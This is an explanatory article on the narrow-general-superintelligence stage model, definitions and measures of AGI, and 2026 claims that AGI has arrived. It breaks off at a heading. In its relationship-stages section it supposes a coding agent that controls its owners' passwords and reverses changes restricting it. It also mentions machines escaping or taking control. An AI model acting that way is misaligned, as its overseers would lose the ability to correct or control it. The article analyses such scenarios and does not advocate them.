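# From narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence: the stage model and the changing relation between AI and people

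## What are the three stages, and what is supposed to change between them?

The stage model of artificial intelligence sorts AI systems into three levels of ability and predicts that AI will progress through them in order: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI, or narrow AI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Teachers, journalists and policy advisers use it to introduce the field. Many of them add an account of how the relation between AI and people will change, in which AI begins as a part of human work, starts to act on its own, comes to compete with people and finally dominates them.

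A narrow system performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. Tim Urban, a blogger who did much to popularise the model, gives the music service Pandora as an example in an article from Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. Pandora can recommend songs to suit a listener's tastes, but it cannot give dating advice. A narrow system can still outperform people at its task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was better at chess than any person alive but could do nothing else.

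AGI roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which human and which tasks, and according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, experts in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics often each have their own. An AGI system could, for example, keep a small firm's accounts, learn employment law when the firm starts hiring, and plan the move to a bigger warehouse a year later. It would do all this about as well as a competent employee, and no engineer would have to rebuild it for each new job.

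A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in almost all domains. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is, because it far exceeds people in only one. A superintelligence would find better drugs than the best chemists and broker better treaties than the best diplomats, and there would be few, if any, intellectual jobs that a person could still do better.

In this model, a system gets broader as it goes from ANI to AGI, then keeps that breadth and gets much better as it goes from AGI to ASI.

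### The relationship stages

The second story has four stages: integration, autonomy, competition and domination. These describe the relation between AI and people, while the capability stages (ANI, AGI and ASI) describe what a system can do. A coding assistant at an online retailer can illustrate all four.

Under integration, AI works as part of human activity, and people set the goals and use the results. For example, a programmer asks an AI assistant for a function, reads the assistant's draft, and decides whether to keep it.

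Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. Suppose the company gives the assistant a standing goal, such as keeping the checkout page working, and lets it find faults, write repairs and install them overnight. The assistant has become an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. The staff may read a log in the morning, or they may stop reading it. A manager can make this change in an afternoon by altering a permission setting, without changing the software.

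Competition begins when AI systems and people seek the same work, resources or influence, so one side's gain can be the other's loss. In the mild version, the company stops replacing programmers who leave because the agent does their work for less. The managers make that choice, and the agent needs no ambitions of its own for it to happen. In a stranger version, the agent itself pursues something people also want, such as computing time the human team had reserved for its own project.

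Domination means that AI systems can decide outcomes that matter to people whether or not people agree. For example, the owners' objections would make no difference if nobody left at the company could run the shop without the agent, or if the agent controlled the passwords and reversed any change that would restrict it.

The stages of capability and the stages of AI's relationship with people are separate sequences, and someone may accept the first and reject the second. A person could expect superintelligence within a few years but deny that it will dominate anyone, because they think people will keep control over what it may do or that its goals will match ours. A person could also doubt that AI will ever be general but still expect fairly limited systems to take jobs and escape effective human control. The claim that the capability stages lead to the relationship stages therefore needs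 its own argument.

### Capability, autonomy and power

Such arguments rely mainly on three concepts that people easily confuse. Capability is what a system can do and how well. Autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement. Power is the ability to determine outcomes that matter to others.

The chess computer has extraordinary capability in its one domain but very little autonomy or power. A thermostat has autonomy, since it runs all winter without anyone's help, but almost no capability. A system can also have power when its capability is poor. *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence* (Stoimenova and Price, 2020) describes a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that an algorithm widely used in the US judicial system was racially biased and highly inaccurate. Despite its poor predictions, the algorithm affected what happened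 to defendants because the courts used it in their decisions. The courts could stop using it, so its power fell short of domination.

*Rise of artificial general intelligence* (Buttazzo, 2023), a survey of the risks and opportunities of intelligent machines, gives a typical example of treating autonomy as a result of capability. Human surgeons now operate surgical robots remotely, and Buttazzo predicts that the robots will become autonomous once automatic decisions are more accurate than human ones. They may, but a hospital would also have to allow it, a regulator would have to approve it, and patients would have to consent. Each of them could refuse a very accurate robot or accept a mediocre one that is cheap.

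### Where the terms come from

Writers linked machines' ability to their control over people long before anyone defined the stages. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines would soon exceed human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but described no step between greater ability and control. Turing also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, so the idea of competition between people and machines was already present.

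In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers modelled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. In the partnership Licklider wanted, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for a decision. The case rested partly on a personal log from 1957 of the hours Licklider spent on technical thinking. About 85 per cent of that time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it into comparable form and plotting graphs, though Licklider admitted that one person's log was a poor sample.

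Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". Machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, after a "fairly long interim" of symbiosis. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also wrote of machine "dominance" in "cerebration", meaning that machines would do most of the thinking, which is a separate matter from who would give the orders.

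One of Licklider's asides challenges the stage model more than the forecast does. In some large computer systems of 1960, the human operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mostly doing jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. These computers were extremely narrow, yet people had already moved from directing the machinery to filling its gaps, without any change of capability stage.

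In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" from "strong" AI, a different pair of terms that has muddled discussion of the stages ever since. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Searle puts this more plainly in an extract in the MIT Open Learning Library, saying that researchers can use computer models of the mind as they use computer models of the weather. On the strong view, a computer with the right program literally has a mind.

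Searle attacked the strong view with a thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. If the rules are good enough, the person's written answers will pass for a native speaker's, but the person still won't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

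Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI is about whether a machine has a mind, so it is a mistake to equate "weak" with narrow and "strong" with general. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. This program was very narrow, yet supporters of strong AI said that it understood the stories. Conversely, Searle's argument is consistent with a machine that can do every job in the economy but understands nothing.

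In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" he knows of is in a 1997 paper on future weapons by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the phrase to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can fill essentially any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They do not have to be "conscious". Gubrud cared whether they could replace people at running a mine or planning a battle.

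Gubrud already doubted that AI would stay at the middle stage for long. A machine with human intelligence does not tire, and its makers can copy it without a twenty-year education, so matching a human probably means surpassing one. Gubrud also expected AI to develop through unfamiliar forms that bypass human equivalence altogether. The paper is a useful corrective to the usual sequence of relationships between AI and people, because it describes how AGI could have terrible results while people still give the orders. Gubrud mentioned the argument that machines will escape human control, but found it more frightening that advanced technology might be divided between warring states. Someone could order a fully automated war machine into action "without delay or resistance".

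The term reappeared independently around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title *Real AI*, and Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for nearly the same idea. Goertzel disliked that label because Searle had given it another meaning, and because its opposite, "weak", seemed too dismissive of a program like Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided "weak" by pairing "strong" with "narrow", which probably helped merge the strong/weak and narrow/general distinctions. Goertzel was not fully satisfied with the new term either, because no real intelligence is totally general.

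The usual definition of the top stage, superintelligence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from inventing scientific ideas to judging wisely and dealing with people. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual could, they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. It does not require autonomy or power, so a superintelligence that only answered questions would meet it.

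The parts of the stage model were available by the late 1990s, and a blog post later brought them to a mass audience. Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on the site Wait But Why, explained to general readers what its first part called the road to superintelligence. An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *The AI Revolution*, reported that the first part had 22,000 social media shares by the day the second came out, and predicted that the essay would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for some years. A few months later Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, recommended it as a primer for the layperson. Urban's second part was titled "Our Immortality or Extinction", so the essay presented the capability stages together with a verdict on humanity's fate.

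The relationship stages lack a comparable history, and no single author is known to have proposed all four as a list. They are best read as a summary of several traditions. Integration belongs to the tradition of engineering human-machine partnerships that Licklider described. Autonomy and competition come from a long debate about automation and jobs. The idea of domination comes from literature, and Turing referred listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* for how machines might take control. None of these texts shows that each stage must lead to the next.

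### How people teach the scheme

*AGI Background* (2024), a briefing from the futures-research organisation The Millennium Project, begins its explanation with the simplest form of the stage model, "There are three kinds of AI: narrow, general, and super". Fuller versions show where the model runs into problems.

Stoimenova and Price, writing for designers, say that people expect AI to develop in three stages. They label the first two "narrow (weak)" and "general (strong)", which merges Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI with the distinction about breadth. Their third stage is either superintelligence or the amplification of human minds. They borrow a definition of general AI that covers systems which "match or exceed" humans in virtually all domains, so it is unclear where general AI ends and superintelligence begins. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine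 Corps University's website, uses the terms superintelligence, AGI and strong AI interchangeably.

Stoimenova and Price think it plausible that the second and third stages will never come, and they turn to the integration of narrow AI into daily life, which was already happening in 2020. One of their examples is a refrigerator that senses what is on its shelves and may order the week's groceries. In the terms used here, that refrigerator has some autonomy but is still very narrow.

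*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines the three levels in a box for readers new to AI. ANI performs a single narrow function at human level or better. AGI can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. ASI surpasses people in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". Bostrom's definition doesn't mention setting goals. Setting goals is a matter of autonomy, so a reader who learns the term from this box also learns part of the relationship sequence.

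Both works also classify present AI as narrow. In 2020 that was easy to defend. Stoimenova and Price were thinking of Netflix recommendations and customer-service chatbots, and they could treat even Tesla's driving software as several narrow systems working together. In 2026 O'Neill and colleagues still report that most experts class ChatGPT with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, though some disagree.

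The label "narrow" has consequences for policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, Glenn says that the principles adopted by governments and bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO are for artificial narrow intelligence, and warns that AGI has had little attention. An official who accepts this and calls every current system narrow will conclude that those principles already cover today's chatbots.

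Yet ChatGPT does not fit O'Neill and colleagues' definition of ANI as a system with a single narrow function, since they say it excels at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, even if it does poorly at long-term memory. It would also fail Urban's Pandora test for narrowness, because it will recommend music and give dating advice in the same conversation. People are not ready to call it AGI, so they seem to call it narrow, the only category the scheme has below that.

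## What makes an AI system general?

ChatGPT fits badly into the three-stage model because "general" can refer both to how many kinds of task a system can do and to how well it does them. A chatbot can attempt almost any task that involves words and still get many of them wrong. A definition of AGI therefore has to specify which tasks count, how wide a range of them a system must handle, and how well it must do them.

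*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of general AI into five families by what each treats as the achievement. One family requires a system to beat people at cognitive tasks, another to replace paid workers, another to match a person's whole profile on mental tests, and another to learn unfamiliar skills quickly. The fifth has no single threshold and places systems on a graded scale. Some critics refuse to choose a definition because they think that deciding which abilities make up intelligence is partly a decision about values, which evidence about machines cannot settle.

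The first family is the easiest to satisfy, because whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks. People who casually say that AGI has arrived usually rely on it, arguing that chatbots already write and code better than the average person. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued more carefully for the same conclusion. They considered breadth the key property of AGI, and language models could already discuss many topics in several languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, agree that breadth is essential, but object that a system that writes code but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough. They propose rating breadth and skill separately.

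### Breadth crossed with skill

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems in a grid they call "Levels of AGI", with rows for performance and columns for generality. Its example systems date from 2023.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: No AI | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
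| Level 1: Emerging (about as good as a person without the skill, or slightly better) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Level 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| Level 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| Level 4: Exceptional, formerly "Virtuoso" (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
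| Level 5: Superhuman (outperforms all humans) | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group is literate adults who are fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may be much better at a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated these systems "Emerging AGI".

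That label fits ChatGPT, which is general but not yet very good. The label also makes "we have AGI" a vague claim unless the speaker gives the level. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by "AGI".

"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. The definition should concern what the system could do if someone used it, whether or not anyone does, because a law or union agreement might prevent a capable system from being used. Under these criteria, an AGI doesn't need a body, but it does need some ability to manage its own thinking, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help.

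The grid's main weakness is that nobody can yet apply it precisely. Morris and colleagues offer no test, and they leave open which tasks make up the general column and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share will be very high and probably below 100 per cent. If a system reached the Competent level on 85 per cent of a large set of tasks, two careful people could disagree about whether it was a Competent AGI. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

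### Generality by degrees

The two columns are also rather crude, because a program that plays only Go and one that masters a range of board games both count as narrow, though the second is broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five levels of generality above a null value for systems that can do nothing.

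| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Work across domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
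| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Work across most domains of human cognitive tasks | None of their examples |
| G.5: Fully general | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None of their examples |

The criticism of the grid as drawn is fair, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. The five levels set no standard of performance beyond words like "mastery" and "successfully", so ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at the same level. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on how one divides up human thinking. Someone who counts law as one domain and someone who counts contract law, tax law and criminal law as three could disagree about whether a system handles the majority of domains.

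Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from generality, and their four example systems rank differently on the two scales. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy of the four because it drives through traffic without human control, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 handles a much broader range of tasks but has the lowest autonomy.

### Definitions that include autonomy

Two influential definitions nevertheless make autonomy part of what AGI means. The best-known economic definition, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is appealing because most people care less about whether a machine can think than about whether it can do their job. It also offers something to measure, since people already put prices on work.

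Morris and colleagues see two problems with using work as the measure. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market value, though they may show up indirectly in the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive. Second, a system produces economic value only once somebody puts it to work. Forecasters sometimes avoid the second problem by asking whether AI *could* fill, say, 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, even if employers have not adopted it. But Aguilera Briones points out that it is hard to determine what AI could do in a workplace without trying it there.

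Systems that are not general can also create economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and responds that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. A machine may also replace a worker because it is cheap and always available, even if it does the job less well. The economic definition is therefore a reasonable guide to what may happen to jobs, but a poor measure of how broadly a system can think.

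Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building AGI and superintelligence, gives autonomy a larger role by defining AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre rejects the phrase "human-level AI" because people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach, and because intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine that matched people on some would already be far ahead on others.

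A "full" AGI would do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight. Aguirre says that no human has this kind of intelligence, and invites readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one. The lower levels are "partial" AGI, which does most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy, and "weak" AGI, which performs at the average human level. Aguirre put the chatbots of 2024 in the weak category.

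Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system. One requires a doctor to approve every treatment plan, and the other lets the system order tests and change prescriptions by itself. Morris and colleagues would give both copies the same rating because their capabilities are the same. Aguirre's definition might distinguish them, depending on what "autonomy" means. If it means the ability to finish a long job without help, it is another capability, and both copies have it. But Aguirre also treats autonomy as something designers can leave out, and recommends very capable "Tool AI" that stays under human control. In that sense, only the second hospital has full AGI.

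This second sense makes a stage in the relation between AI and people part of the definition of a capability stage. A system counts as AGI only if it already acts without human involvement, so the prediction that AGI will be autonomous is true by definition and gives no reason to expect that the owners of a capable, general system will let it act alone. Aguirre's definition suits its purpose of identifying the systems that governments should prevent, and Aguirre thinks the danger lies in the combination of the three properties. But to find out whether greater capability *leads* to autonomy, we need to define the two separately. Morris and colleagues do this by treating a system's autonomy as a choice by its designers and users, which capability makes possible but does not determine.

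### A score out of a hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to define AGI precisely enough to measure it. They define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. They take ten domains from it and assign ten points to each, so a total of 100 means AGI.

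| Domain | Example of what a tester might ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | The warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | A travel plan that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
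| Working memory | A list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | A grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Many uses for a pencil; facts without inventions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | The way out of a maze in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | A transcript of a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | As much copied text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
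| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These October 2025 scores cover models of that time and earlier, but their unevenness is of lasting interest. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. This is a good example of jagged capability, which means that one system can be far above people on some tasks and below them on others.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that engineers can hide such gaps with workarounds, which can lead people to think AGI is closer than it is. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time somebody uses it. A model that often misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. Both workarounds help, but rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

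The total should be treated with some caution for other reasons too. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities to test but no fixed set of questions, so people grade each system by hand and may reach different totals. They admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They also recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage and would then have to relearn its job every day.

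### How the average changes the answer

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging scores across domains because strength in one can then make up for weakness in another. Full marks in mathematics, for example, can offset a zero in memory. Fourati thinks general intelligence does not work this way because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term storage.

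GPT-5's percentage scores in the ten domains are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is their sum divided by ten, which is 57. Another way to average them is the geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, which is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Fourati treats both as cases of one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

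Much depends on this choice, as a small change to GPT-5's profile shows. Suppose a lenient tester had scored it one out of ten for memory storage instead of zero.

| Way of averaging | GPT-5 as scored | With one point for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 10 |

The extra point barely changes GPT-5's arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean from the bottom of the scale to almost halfway up. Stricter means expose severe weaknesses that the arithmetic mean can hide, but they can also make a tester's small judgement call look like a huge advance.

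Fourati's compromise is to average M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 and replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which is why Fourati's table shows a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 rather than zero.) This average still heavily penalises any system with a zero. Apart from the effect of that tiny number, a zero in one domain makes M(p) zero for half the range of p, so the combined score cannot exceed half the arithmetic mean. The brilliant office worker with no memory, who scored 90 before, would score less than 40.

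Fourati supports the new measure by noting that its results resemble scores on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because the tests have their own scales, and a different pair of tests would have given different scores for comparison. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

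Different purposes may also call for different values of p. A translator who forgets yesterday's letter can still translate today's, so other strengths largely make up for a poor memory in that job, but a social worker who follows a family for a year needs a good memory. The same test results could give GPT-5 a score of 57, 24 or 0 for how close it was to AGI in 2025, depending on how much the person scoring it thought strengths could make up for weaknesses.

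The same problem occurs within each domain. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning came from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for working out rules from examples, and no marks for adapting to feedback. Using a weighted geometric mean of those parts lowers its reasoning score from 70 to 19 per cent. Fourati also applied the method to four models' scores on 17 ordinary benchmarks, including those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how balanced their scores were.

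### Learning, and profiles without a total

GPT-5 scored zero because it failed to learn anything that lasted, and the fifth family of definitions focuses on learning. As Aguilera Briones explains, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for. On this view, a student who masters chess in a month shows more intelligence than a program that needed millions of games to reach the same standard. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 per cent of a private set.

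This approach guards against a system that looks clever because it has seen the answers, but it may only measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. A person who found such puzzles baffling but could run a farm, learn Portuguese and comfort a grieving friend would have a good claim to general intelligence.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats learning as one of several abilities and does not combine them into a single score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The list does not include mathematics, and the paper treats speed as something to measure separately.

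Their procedure has three steps. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The testers then work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty and report the ten results with their uncertainty. A system might beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning but 20 per cent at social cognition.

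Burnell and colleagues discuss what it would mean for a system to beat the median person, or reach the 99th percentile, on all ten faculties. They say that a significant weakness in even one would probably prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. That makes the weakest faculty decisive, as in the strictest of Fourati's averages, but a profile also shows which faculty is weak. The framework is still a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

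### What the definitions disagree about

Aguilera Briones examined how much the choice of family matters by using a common argument from 2023 to 2025, that generative AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the family based on outperforming people at tasks could support the claim, provided one accepted the choice of tasks. The claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence about jobs. The systems rated Emerging on the graded scale, and the tests used in the mental-test and learning families did not establish that they were AGI.

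The argument is persuasive partly because it switches standards. It compares AI with a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but drops their requirement that the AI match that adult across all ten domains. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the rating alone, so others need to check the ratings, but the point about switching standards doesn't depend on them.

Definitions of general AI differ in which humans they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use people who have the relevant skill, Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and Aguirre uses top experts. A system that beats 40 per cent of the people who can do algebra falls short of Competent on Morris and colleagues' grid, but it might do better than most of a representative sample, where many people have forgotten their algebra. One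 definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) sets a still higher standard, requiring an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which many people would call superintelligence.

Definitions of general AI differ in which tasks they count. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for keeping a musical beat, though few employers pay for that skill. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which includes tasks that few well-educated adults can do, such as drafting a merger agreement. A system could therefore improve greatly by one standard and not at all by the other.

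Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system needs physical skills. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has proposed tests for AGI that include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which a system without a robot body would fail. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but that AGI doesn't require it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can do almost all human work, including physical work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but doesn't make clear whether that includes physical jobs such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include them, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

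**Is prompted performance enough?** A good test result may depend heavily on the person who set the test. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results. Some skilled users sold their prompts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

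Definitions also differ in how much they require a system to act on its own. A system that answers every question as well as the best specialist, but acts only when asked, could reach a high level of AGI on the grid. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy, and Aguirre would call it a tool.

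## Have today's systems reached general intelligence?

In September 2026 two leaders of the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told people at the launch, "Welcome to the AGI era." He added in a later interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

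Brockman's claim is hard to pin down. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets the launch remarks as a historical claim that people may one day date the AGI era from Astra, much as they date the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features. That could turn out to be true even if Astra fails every test of AGI.

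Huang's claim was blunter. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus said it came with "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make it. He plainly did. According to Fortune (2026), Huang's post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web titled its report *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. These are good reasons to look for better evidence, but they don't show that Huang was wrong.

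The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, looked for that evidence a week after the launch. It compared Astra's public results with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Society says the field has no generally accepted test, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. It cites evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot account for. Some of the other tests need more than a chatbot. The coffee test, which Scientific American describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee, would require Astra to have a robot body.

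Astra does have scores on many newer tests, including these from OpenAI:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
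| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, concludes that Astra rivals or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails in long, vaguely defined processes. This is probably right, though the table only weakly supports it. Each test has its own scale, and a score of 41.4 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how an office worker would do on the same tasks.

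### The ARC-AGI-3 result

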